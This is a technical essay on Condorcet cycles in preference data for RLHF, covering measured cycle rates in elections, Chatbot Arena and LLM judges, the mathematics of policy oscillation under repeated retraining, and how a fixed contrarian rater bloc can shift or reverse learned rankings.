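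The assumption of three or more raters often fails too, since developers usually pay for one label per comparison. If one consistent person labels all the pairs for a prompt, the labels cannot form a cycle. If a different person labels each pair and opinion is evenly split, the labels are independent coin flips. They form a cycle 25% of the time with three answers. With four answers, the figure is 62.5%, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of labels give a consistent order.

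### Near-ties and false cycles

Sampling noise can produce a cycle where the population has none. Suppose the true majority order is 1, 2, 3. If noise reverses only the contest between 1 and 2, the result is the order 2, 1, 3, which has no cycle. A false cycle requires noise to reverse either the contest between 1 and 3 alone, or both the contest between 1 and 2 and the contest between 2 and 3. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the contest between 1 and 3 is the most lopsided, so a false cycle is likely only when all three contests are close.

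The table compares two populations. In the first, 52% prefer answer 1 to 2, 52% prefer 2 to 3 and 54% prefer 1 to 3, which fits the Bradley–Terry model and contains no cycle. The second has a true cycle, in which each answer beats the next by two to one. A different person provides each label, and the number of labels is always odd to rule out ties.

| Labels per pair | Chance that labels form a cycle: near-ties, no true cycle | Chance that labels form a cycle: true two-to-one cycle |
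|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 24% | 68% |
| 101 | 18% | over 99% |
| 1,001 | 1.5% | over 99% |

With one label per pair, a strong true cycle looks much like noise. Even with 101 labels per pair, many false cycles remain among near-tied answers. A developer who suspects a cycle can collect fresh labels on the same three pairs and check whether the share of labels supporting the cycle is reliably above one half for every pair. The result depends on the pair with the closest majority. Fresh labels are important if the developer found the triple by searching through many, because such a search picks out cycles that arose by chance.

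### Elections

The largest cross-country study, *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), found almost no cycles. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, each with about 1,730 respondents who rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. When the ratings were converted into rankings, a cycle left only one election without a Condorcet winner, Peru's presidential election of 2011. Of all 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, five were cyclic (0.06%), compared with about 710 expected under impartial culture, which assumes that every ranking is equally likely.

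To check for sampling error, Barbaro and Kurella redrew the respondents of each election 10,000 times, with replacement. In the Peruvian case, 73.9% of the redrawn samples had no cycle, and after weighting for under-represented groups of voters, none did. A single close contest need not produce a cycle. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats beat the Christian Democrats in about a quarter of the redrawn samples, but no sample contained a cycle, because the Christian Democrats' lead over the Greens was secure.

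Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. Voters tend to like parties close to their own position, so few rank the middle one of three parties last. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, by contrast, each option is somebody's last choice. Feedback may have a similar structure when raters mainly judge correctness, but perhaps less so when they weigh detail against brevity or warmth against frankness. Borda rankings also did well in the surveys, where 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

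Actual ballots give similar results, but small online polls do not. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how many ranked-choice contests had a Condorcet winner:

| Contests | Number | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
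| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 5,884 (26.4%) |

*Averages for the polls that had a Condorcet winner.

The online polls are more like feedback data, with many options and few voters. However, the 26.4% of polls without a Condorcet winner is not a cycle rate, because it also includes ties for first place, which are common with only a few dozen voters.

The ballots in the two American exceptions did contain cycles, but these depended on small margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the three pairwise margins were 15, 73 and 225 votes. Even the largest put the winner only about one percentage point above half. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the margins were 46, 299 and 557 votes, so 24 voters switching their preference in the closest pair would have removed the cycle.

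### Human votes on language models

The closest public substitute for a feedback pool is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations, covering 20 models, and found a cycle among three weak ones: gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle among the same three models, but GPT-4 beat every other model it included and was therefore a Condorcet winner ranked above the cycle.

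A much larger sample suggests that allowing for such cycles barely improves predictions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models. It compared a Bradley–Terry model with more flexible ones, including one that can represent cyclic win rates. On votes not used for fitting, the flexible models reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.2 units out of about 1,050, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs of language models. Bradley–Terry did fail in another way. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive contests with its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This misfit involves no cycle, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit is not in itself evidence of cyclic preferences.

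These results come from comparisons between models, while RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. Averaging over prompts can hide cycles that occur on individual prompts if they run in different directions. It can also create a cycle when no single prompt has one, because the ranking of models can vary between prompts as it does between voters. Arena votes can't show whether individual prompts have cycles, since each prompt gets only one judgement.

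There is little direct evidence of how often pooled preferences between individual answers form cycles. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* states that researchers have observed cycles in human feedback, but it cites earlier work for this and gives no rate. Cyclic matrices built from the scores in HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers, show that a cycle can be constructed from such data, but not how often one occurs. To measure the rate, a developer would need many human labels on every pair in a set of answers to the same prompt.

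### Model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters, and a model can easily compare every pair of answers. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on RewardBench2, a benchmark with four answers per prompt. Between 5% and 9% of the samples contained a cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 62.5% of samples. The paper attributes most of the cycles to random error "under our noise model". This is plausible, but it depends on the noise model's assumptions, and the cycle rate alone can't confirm it. The evidence would be stronger if the cycles disappeared when the judge repeated the same comparisons.

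*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using summaries of 30 documents by eight systems. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of documents had at least one three-way cycle. These rates can't be compared directly with the previous one, because eight summaries form 56 triples and four answers form only 4. The paper argues that the cycles are not random noise because they concentrate in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differ only subtly in quality. But noise would produce the same pattern, since it more easily changes which summary a judge prefers when the two are nearly tied. In the document with the most cycles, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic. Deciding every comparison by coin flip would give 14 on average and often 17 or more.

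Other evidence points to both noise and bias as sources of cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several judges on the same collection of summaries and found that less reliable judges produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90. That fits the noise explanation. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers 20 models and links cycles to the order in which the judge sees the two answers. Repeating a comparison in the same order wouldn't remove this bias, so a test for true cycles should also swap the order.

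Pooling many judgements reduces inconsistency but may not eliminate it. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examined models' preferences between pairs of numbers, cities and names, taking the majority result across 50 wordings of the question for each pair. Removing every cycle from these results required discarding 17% of the comparisons for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. For names, the two least consistent wordings each required discarding about 28% when used alone. The remaining cycles could come from wordings that favour different rankings, as X, Y and Z do, or from near-ties between items the model hardly distinguishes. Telling these causes apart would require knowing the size of the majorities or holding a second round of votes.

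## When repeated retraining makes the policy circle

A Condorcet cycle in a fixed pool gives the same ranking every time the developer refits. The ranking can change when the developer trains in rounds and raters compare answers written by the current policy, because each round then changes the sampling distribution μ, and μ determines which answer in a cycle comes first. Chen and colleagues worked out when such a loop settles and when the policy circles for ever.

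### The update from one round to the next

Their model has one prompt, a fixed preference matrix P and unlimited comparisons. Opinions never change and there is no sampling noise, so any movement comes from the loop itself. In round t, the developer draws the answers for comparison from a mixture of the current policy π_t and a fixed source π_0, such as an older model:

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0

The reference policy for the round is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed base reference:

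reference_t ∝ π_t^α × base^(1 − α)

Training then produces the next policy:

π_(t+1) = softmax(log reference_t + βPμ_t)

Softmax exponentiates each entry and rescales the results to sum to 1. Entry i of Pμ_t is answer i's Borda score against the answers sampled in that round, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(β × Borda score). These probabilities maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty, with the Borda score as the reward. The formula is exact for IPO and needs a small correction, derived below, for a Bradley–Terry reward model.

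Both mixtures are common in practice. Developers often add the current model's answers to their preference data, which raises λ, and some regularly replace the reference with a recent version of the model, which raises α.

### One turn of the circle

This example uses the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2, in which each answer beats the next with probability 70%. The parameters are α = 0.9, β = 5 and λ = 1, and the base reference is uniform. The policy starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% on answers 1, 2 and 3.

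Since answer 1 is the most common opponent, the Borda scores are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52, and the update moves probability towards answer 3, which beats answer 1. Answer 2 gains next, and then answer 1 again. Running the update gives:

| Round | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| 8 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| 11 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 52 | 12% | 14% | 74% |
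| 56 | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| 61 | 74% | 11% | 15% |

After 11 rounds the policy favours answer 1 again, more strongly than at the start. The swings grow for about 50 rounds and then level off. From then on, each answer in turn peaks at about 74%, and a full cycle takes about 13 rounds.

The policy overshoots because it responds late. With α = 0.9, most of an answer's accumulated advantage carries over through the reference, so the answer stays common for several rounds after its Borda score has dropped below average. With α = 0 nothing carries over, but the policy still responds to the previous round's opponents, and this one-round delay is enough to make it overshoot if β is large. At α = 0, λ = 1 and β = 20, the policy eventually gives about 98% probability to answer 1 in one round, answer 3 in the next and answer 2 in the one after.

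### When the even mixture becomes unstable

If the policy gives each answer exactly one third, all three Borda scores are ½ and nothing changes. Whether the policy circles depends on what happens after a small deviation from this even mixture. Let δ be the deviation, a list of three numbers that sum to zero, and let A be the matrix P with ½ subtracted from every entry. When the base reference and the fixed source are both uniform, a small deviation becomes

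δ_next = αδ + (βλ/3)Aδ

The first term is the part that the reference carries over, and the second comes from the change in Borda scores. Three-number deviations that sum to zero form a plane. In that plane, A turns each deviation through a right angle and multiplies its length by √3 × a. The two terms are therefore perpendicular, and by Pythagoras' theorem each round multiplies the length of the deviation by

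√(α² + a²β²λ²/3)

In the language of linear algebra, the update has eigenvalues α ± iβλa/√3, and this square root is their size. If it is below 1, small deviations spiral inwards and the policy returns to the even mixture. If it is above 1, they spiral outwards. This gives Proposition 12 of Chen and colleagues: the policy oscillates around the even mixture and doesn't converge to it if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

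The eigenvalues also give the speed of the rotation. Each round turns the deviation by the angle whose tangent is βλa/(√3 × α).

The proof concerns policies near the even mixture, which leaves open whether the policy could spiral away and settle somewhere else. For α below 1 it can't, because the loop has only one resting point. Suppose that π and ρ were both resting points. Subtracting their equations gives

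(1 − α)(log π − log ρ) = βλA(π − ρ)

apart from a constant added to every entry. Now multiply each entry by the matching entry of π − ρ and add up the results. The right side becomes zero, because A_ij = −A_ji and the terms cancel in pairs. The left side is positive unless π and ρ are equal, because the logarithm is an increasing function. The two resting points must therefore be the same. This argument works for any preference matrix, cyclic or not.

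When α = 1, the reference is always the latest policy, and the even mixture is unstable for every positive βλ. Each round, the KL divergence between the even mixture and the policy grows by log Σ_i π_i e^(βλ(Aπ)_i). By Jensen's inequality, this increase is at least βλ Σ_i π_i(Aπ)_i, which is zero. The policy therefore moves further from the even mixture in every round. Eventually it puts almost all its probability on one answer for longer and longer stretches before moving to the next.

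### When convergence is certain

Theorem 13 of Chen and colleagues gives a condition under which the policy converges from any starting point, for any number of answers and any P:

α + (βλ/2) × ‖A‖ < 1

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, which is √3 × a for the symmetric cycle. The proof compares the log-probabilities of two policies. The reference carries over a fraction α of the difference between them. Softmax at least halves the difference when it converts log-probabilities into probabilities, and the Borda scores then multiply it by at most βλ‖A‖. If α + βλ‖A‖/2 is less than 1, any two policies move closer together in every round and converge to the same point.

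Chen and colleagues describe ‖A‖ as a measure of how much cycling the preferences can cause, but it is a loose one, because consistent preferences can also make it large. With two answers, which can't form a cycle, ‖A‖ still reaches its maximum of ½ if one answer always wins. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but often far from necessary. It becomes stricter with more answers. A developer who knows nothing about P except the number of answers, K, has to assume that ‖A‖ could be as large as (K − 1)/2. With a fixed reference, the condition then requires βλ to be below 4/(K − 1), or about 0.04 for 100 answers.

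The table gives the thresholds for a cycle with a = 0.2. The last column anticipates the Bradley–Terry version.

| Reference refresh α | Convergence guaranteed for βλ below | Even mixture unstable for βλ above | Rounds per turn at the onset | Bradley–Terry version unstable for βλ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 3.8 | 14 | 0.94 |
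| 0.99 | 0.058 | 1.2 | 44 | 0.31 |
| 1 | never | 0 | – | 0 |

With α = 0 and βλ between 5.8 and 8.7, small deviations from the even mixture die out, but neither result rules out a lasting cycle that starts far from that mixture. The range of βλ between the guarantee and the instability is much wider at α = 0.9.

For consistent raters who each judge every pair, a is at most ⅙, so all the thresholds on βλ are at least 20% higher. For instance, the instability at α = 0 starts at βλ = 10.4.

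A developer can stop the circling by reducing β, by mixing in more answers from a fixed source, or by keeping the reference closer to a fixed model. The first two work only if α is below 1. Only the product βλ matters here, so the table also shows the effect of λ. At α = 0.9 and β = 5, the loop is unstable with fully on-policy sampling, but taking a third of the answers from a uniform source lowers βλ to 3.3 and makes the even mixture stable.

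### With a Bradley–Terry reward model

The update above uses the Borda score itself as the reward, while a Bradley–Terry model puts the scores on the logistic scale. At the best fit, an answer's Borda score equals its predicted win rate, Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j). Near the even mixture all the scores are close to zero, and σ(x) is approximately ½ + x/4. An answer's Borda score is then ½ plus a quarter of its score r, measured from the average score. The fitted rewards are therefore four times as far apart as the Borda scores, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 4. The condition for instability becomes

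α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 > 1

Chen and colleagues derive the same factor of 4 for DPO. The factor is exact only for small deviations from the even mixture, but these determine whether the mixture is stable.

The convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. With three answers, α = 0, λ = 0.5 and a uniform fixed source, it requires βλ to be below about 0.007, while instability in the example starts at 2.2. Most practical settings are above the 0.007 limit, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer.

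The usual KL coefficient for DPO is about 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, so its inverse, β, is about 10. With a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, a cycle then makes the even mixture unstable once a exceeds 0.043, which means each answer beats the next in more than 54.3% of comparisons. If half the answers come from a fixed source, this threshold rises to 58.7%. A two-to-one cycle, at 66.7%, is well above both thresholds.

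This comparison probably overstates the risk. The formula assumes every round of training reaches the exact optimum, but real runs stop after a limited number of gradient steps, so the policy moves less than β allows. A language model also can't adjust its answers to each prompt independently, and cycles on different prompts may pull the shared parameters in different directions. Still, the usual KL penalty is too weak to rule out oscillation in theory.

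### Oscillation without a majority cycle

The symmetric matrix is a special case. For any three answers, the same calculation at the loop's resting point gives the condition for instability as

α² + 9c²β²λ²π₁π₂π₃ > 1

where π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the probabilities at the resting point and c is the circular remainder, the average of the three majority margins round the circle. In the symmetric cycle c equals a and each probability is ⅓, which gives Proposition 12 again.

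The condition can hold even when the majorities do not form a cycle. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 with a 70% majority, 2 beats 3 with 70%, and 1 beats 3 with 51%. These majorities are consistent and answer 1 is the Condorcet winner, but the remainder is still (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.01)/3 = 0.13. With α = 0, λ = 1 and β = 25, the resting point is about 66%, 6.5% and 27.5% for answers 1, 2 and 3, and the left side of the condition is 1.1, so the policy keeps moving. Answer 1 stays the most likely throughout, but its probability rises and falls by about 20 percentage points every four rounds.

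Low rates of Condorcet cycles are therefore only partly reassuring for a developer who retrains repeatedly. A near-cycle, in which one narrow majority prefers the opposite of what would complete the cycle, can have almost the same effect. But it takes stronger updates, because one answer's slight advantage makes the answers' probabilities at the resting point unequal, which lowers their product.

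### Collapse when preferences are consistent

If preferences are strongly transitive, the problem with the same loop is instead that the policy becomes more and more concentrated on the top answer. In Theorem 14, Chen and colleagues assume a slightly stricter form of the condition, where the higher-ranked of two answers also does strictly better against at least one opponent. Because the Borda order no longer depends on the sampling, the top answer gains in every round.

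If there are two answers and 60% of raters prefer the first, the Borda scores differ by 0.1 regardless of the sampling. With β = 5 and both answers starting at 50%, one round moves the log of the ratio between their probabilities from 0 to 0.5, which raises the first answer's probability to 62%.

- With a fixed reference (α = 0), it stays at 62%, because every round starts from the same reference.
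- With α = 0.9, the reference retains nine tenths of the log-ratio from the previous round. The log-ratio rises towards 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which corresponds to 99.3%.
- With α = 1, the log-ratio grows by 0.5 in every round and the probability approaches 100%.

If the reference follows the policy closely enough, the policy therefore almost always gives the answer that a 60% majority prefers. Over many rounds, the update multiplies small advantages by up to 1/(1 − α). When preferences are consistent, these advantages build up for one answer, but in a cycle the advantage passes to the next answer before it can build up.

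Chen and colleagues conclude that more on-policy sampling also increases the concentration, but the evidence for this is weaker than for α and β. Their lower bound on the top answer's probability depends on λ(1 − λ), which is largest when half the answers come from the policy and falls beyond that. In their simulations, the diversity of the final policy rose slightly on average as λ increased. The two-answer example shows why λ need not matter, since the gap in Borda scores there is the same for every μ.

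### The HelpSteer simulation

Chen and colleagues tested these results on less regular matrices using the HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated 35,331 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They selected four answers for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they chose one of the five qualities at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference between the answers' scores on that quality into a preference.

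This produced 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones (1.6% of the total). Chen and colleagues left out the other 2,455, which were neither. They ran the update on each remaining matrix for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy, with many combinations of α, β and λ.

On the cyclic matrices, the policy mostly settled when β and λ were small. The average size of the oscillations grew with α and with βλ, as the theory predicts. Their size also varied widely between matrices, and some matrices needed stronger updates than others before the policy oscillated visibly. On the strongly transitive matrices, higher α or β pushed the policy towards a single answer.

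In one cyclic matrix, three answers form a cycle, each beating the next with a 73% share, and a fourth answer beats none of them. The policy settled with the lowest settings but oscillated with α = 0.45 and βλ = 8. It also oscillated with α = 0.9 and a βλ value printed as 0.4. That value is probably a misprint for 4.0, because the resting point would be stable at 0.4.

The simulation supports the formulas beyond three symmetric answers, but the cycles came from how the matrices were built. If a random draw compares answers 1 and 2 on helpfulness, 2 and 3 on verbosity, and 3 and 1 on correctness, the three results can easily form a cycle. No rater compared the answers this way. The method also creates unusually strong cycles. A lead of 1 point gives a share of 73%, so three such pairs can form a cycle with a = 0.23, above the limit of ⅙ for consistent raters. The 1.6% figure is therefore weak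 evidence of how often human preferences are cyclic.

Chen and colleagues simulated the policy as a list of four probabilities and applied the formula exactly in each round. They did not retrain a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy would still circle with limited training, shared parameters and a much larger set of possible answers.

In another simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated each matrix entry from five simulated comparisons and kept the estimates fixed during the run. The oscillations persisted, but their timing varied between runs because the estimates differed, so averaging over runs partly cancelled them. A developer who monitors an average over thousands of prompts could miss oscillations on individual prompts for the same reason.

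The other repeated the experiment with DPO. Oscillations again grew with β and λ, but α had only a marginal effect on their average size. The factor of 4 may explain this, since a higher α changes little if β and λ alone put the loop far inside the unstable region.

### Has anyone observed it?

Game-playing agents can circle in this way during *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play leads to general improvement only if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, which may not hold in games like rock-paper-scissors. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) tested several forms of self-play on repeated rock-paper-scissors. When agents trained only against their latest version, almost every saved version alternated between beating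 and losing to earlier and later ones. Agents that trained against their full history did not circle. Mixing old opponents into training resembles lowering λ, so the result fits the theory, but the "preferences" came from the rules of the game rather than human feedback.

The closest experiment with language models is in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained a preference model that adds a circular component to the usual scores, and used it to train language models in rounds. The basic update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × its win rate against the current policy). This is the loop above with α = 1 and λ = 1, which is unstable for every symmetric cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium if the updates are small enough, but the individual policies can keep circling even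 when their average settles.

They report no cycling, but they trained for only three rounds, too few to see a cycle repeat. In one configuration, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, peaked at 45.5% in the second round, but a single peak could have many causes. Benchmarks of this kind also compare the model with a fixed opponent, so a policy could circle between styles of similar quality without much change in its score.

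*COMAL* (2024) covers a longer run of up to 42 updates, in seven passes over the training prompts. One of the algorithms tested, INPO, trains a policy against itself with a KL penalty. With a small penalty, INPO barely improved and declined slightly between the second and fourth passes. Its win rate fell after the fifth pass whether the penalty was small or large. This is a decline rather than a cycle, and overfitting to the preference model would explain it more simply. The win rates are averages against the best versions from seven training methods, so they don't show whether late versions lost to early ones that intermediate versions had beaten.

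Other repeated-training experiments also show no signs of circling. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), a language model went through four rounds of self-play on 30,000 prompts. Some benchmark scores rose and others fell, while overall ability improved. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeatedly retrained reward models on AlpacaFarm, a controlled test environment. The policies usually exploited errors in the reward model less from round to round as the reward models approached the true preferences. Neither experiment was designed to create cyclic preferences, so the lack of oscillation is weak evidence against the theory.

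A retraining loop can also go wrong without any cycle in the preferences. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes a policy that finds answers which the reward model overrates. The next reward model learns mainly from those answers, which can reinforce the error and make the policy drift steadily towards poor answers with high scores. This happens because standard training ignores how the policy's current answers will change the reward model. In small-scale tests, the drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. In the model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the policy circles even though the developer measures P perfectly.

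To detect a cycle in a real run, a developer would have to save the policy after every round and have the same raters compare the saved versions on the same prompts. If the policy were circling, each version would beat those from a few rounds earlier but lose to some older ones, in a regular pattern. At α = 0.9, the run would need a few dozen rounds to show the pattern repeating, far more than the three or four in most of these experiments.

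## What a fixed contrarian bloc can and cannot do

A fixed contrarian bloc's votes never change, so they cannot make training oscillate by themselves. The bloc can still change which answers win, and at certain sizes it turns a pool of raters with consistent majorities into one with a Condorcet cycle. If the developer then retrains repeatedly on the model's own answers, the policy may oscillate.

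### One shift, then nothing

Suppose the bloc supplies a share q of the comparisons on every pair. If R is the preference matrix of the other raters and B is the bloc's, the pool's matrix is

P = (1 − q)R + qB

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same kind of average to derive the cycle of X, Y and Z from their three rankings. The examples below are calculations, not experiments, and apply the formula to a bloc and a larger group.

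If q doesn't change, neither does P. Borda scores combine in the same way, so each answer's score moves once, from its value among the other raters towards its value in the bloc's ranking. After that, refitting gives the same ranking every time. In the networks Boudourides studies, fixed camps keep other people's rankings moving, but only because those people react to the camps.

With only two answers, a fixed bloc can't cause oscillation in a retraining loop either, because the policy still moves steadily towards one resting point. The loop can greatly amplify the bloc's effect on where that point is, however. In the earlier example with α = 0.9, β = 5 and a 60% majority for the first answer, a bloc that always votes for the second answer has this effect:

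| Bloc share q | Pool's preference for the first answer | Policy's final probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 54% | 88% |
| 20% | 48% | 27% |
| 30% | 42% | 2% |

### The share that flips a pair

Suppose a fraction p of the other raters prefer one answer to another, and the bloc always votes the opposite way. The favourite's share of the pool is (1 − q)p, which falls below one half when

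q > (2p − 1) / (2p)

| Other raters who prefer the favourite | Bloc share that flips the pair |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 50% |

The bloc needs close to half of the comparisons only when nearly everyone else agrees.

Because a reward model ranks answers by Borda score, the bloc can also change the learned ranking without flipping a majority. Suppose 60% of the other raters prefer answer i to answer j, and i and j do equally well against every other answer. If the bloc ranks j first and i last, i loses every comparison the bloc makes, not only those with j. With K answers that raters compare equally often, j overtakes i once the bloc's share q exceeds 0.2/(K − 0.8). This threshold is 16.7% for two answers, 9.1% for three and 2.2% for ten. At the ten-answer threshold, about 59% of the pool still prefers i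 to j.

The bloc's members need not believe that i is the worst answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the learned model, and ranking i last is one way to do that.

### A reversed ranking can create a cycle

Suppose there are three answers and the other raters fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Of these raters, 60% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and 60% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, so the odds are 1.5 in both cases. Under the model, the odds of preferring answer 1 to answer 3 are the product, 2.25, which means 9/13 of these raters (69.2%) prefer answer 1 to answer 3. The bloc always reports the reverse ranking, 3, 2, 1.

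The bloc votes against the majority on all three pairs, but the pairs flip at different values of q. The two pairs with 60% majorities flip at q = 1/6 (16.7%), and the outer pair flips at q = 5/18 (27.8%). Between these values, answer 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2 and 2 beats 1, which is a Condorcet cycle.

| Bloc share q | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 | Borda scores of 1, 2, 3 | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
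| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 0.597, 0.500, 0.403 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 0.554, 0.500, 0.446 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 20% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 55.4% | 0.511, 0.500, 0.489 | cycle |
| 22.6% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | cycle |
| 25% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 51.9% | 0.490, 0.500, 0.510 | cycle |
| 30% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 48.5% | 0.468, 0.500, 0.532 | 3, 2, 1 |

Liu and colleagues prove that a pool with no exact ties and no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle, which helps to explain the gap between the two thresholds. At q = 1/6 the bloc is large enough to stop answer 1 from beating every other answer, but answer 3 doesn't beat both other answers until q passes 5/18. Between those values there is no Condorcet winner, so there must be a cycle.

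The Borda scores all tie when (1 − q)(3/5 + 9/13) = 1, which gives q = 19/84, or about 0.226. The three winning shares are then equal as well, and the pool is an exact symmetric cycle with margin

a = ½ − (65/84 × 3/5) = 1/28 ≈ 0.036

Nearly all of this cycle comes from the bloc, whose ranking has a circular remainder of ⅙. The other raters' Bradley–Terry preferences have a remainder of only 1/390, in the opposite direction. At the balance point, the two groups' score differences cancel, leaving a remainder of 1/28, which is 0.226 × ⅙ minus a small correction for the other raters' remainder.

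With a fixed pool, the policy stays at its reference at the balance point, as in any symmetric cycle. The bloc cancels the effect of the other raters' preferences but does not impose its own. The reward model ranks the answers 1, 2, 3 on one side of the balance point and 3, 2, 1 on the other.

The learned ranking can therefore reverse if the bloc's share varies between data collections. Suppose it is 21% in spring and 24% in autumn. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, β = 10 and a uniform reference, answer 1 gets about 64% of the combined probability of answers 1 and 3 in spring, and about 38% in autumn. This happens without a feedback loop or any rater changing their mind. If the bloc's share kept rising and falling, changes in turnout would make the model's preference rise and fall too.

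A developer might also mistake a cycle this weak for noise. The winner of each pair gets 53.6% of the labels, so each pair needs nearly 800 labels before the winner's lead is twice its standard error.

### Only the exact reverse will do

If the other raters satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the bloc's ranking in this example is the only fixed ranking of three answers that can create a cycle.

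Suppose their order is 1, 2, 3, where a share x prefers 1 to 2, a share y prefers 2 to 3, and a share z prefers 1 to 3. All three shares exceed one half, and z is at least as large as x and y. A cycle could run in either direction.

Suppose first that the pool prefers 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The pool then reverses the other raters' preferences on the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. The bloc must have caused both reversals, so it ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 1, which makes its full ranking 3, 2, 1.

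Suppose instead that the pool prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The bloc must rank 3 above 1 and be large enough to flip that pair, so (1 − q)z is below one half. Wherever the bloc puts answer 2, it must also rank 3 above 2, or 2 above 1, or both. The other raters' majority on each of those pairs is no larger than z, so the bloc flips at least one of them too, which makes the cycle impossible.

The reverse ranking creates a cycle when q lies between 1 − 1/(2 max(x, y)) and 1 − 1/(2z). No such q exists if z equals the larger of x and y. This is the case when the other raters are unanimous, for example, because all three pairs then flip at q = 1/2. Two camps that each hold a single ranking therefore never produce a cycle.

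*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, reports cycle rates on nine criteria, all at or below the 21.1% expected from uniformly random rankings. The paper concludes that the designers share a weak common ordering and do not form factions. The data fit that explanation, but a low cycle rate can't exclude every kind of faction. In the example above, a bloc with either 15% or 30% of the comparisons creates no cycle.

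With more than three answers, the argument applies to each triple separately. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a bloc can create a cycle only if it exactly reverses the other raters' order on at least one triple. The proportion of possible rankings that do this rises from one in six with three answers to 99.5% with ten (all but 16,796 of 3,628,800). The bloc's share must also fall within the right range for at least one of the triples it reverses.

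The proof fails without strong stochastic transitivity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, notes that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects of the objects decide different comparisons. In the near-cycle from the discussion of retraining, 70% prefer 1 to 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3, and only 51% prefer 1 to 3. A bloc that ranks the answers 3, 1, 2 needs just under 2% of the comparisons to complete the cycle. Completing the cycle hardly alters a retraining loop, though, because the circular remainder stays at about 0.13.

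### How strong the cycle can be

For any equally spaced Bradley–Terry triple, let t be the odds of preferring each answer to the next. At the balance point, the margin is

a = (t − 1) / (2(2t² + t + 1))

If t is close to 1, the outer majority is barely larger than the others, so the two thresholds are close together. If t is very large, all the majorities are nearly unanimous and again flip at nearly the same bloc size. The margin is largest, about 0.047, at t = 1 + √2, where 70.7% prefer each answer to the next and the bloc needs 36% of the comparisons.

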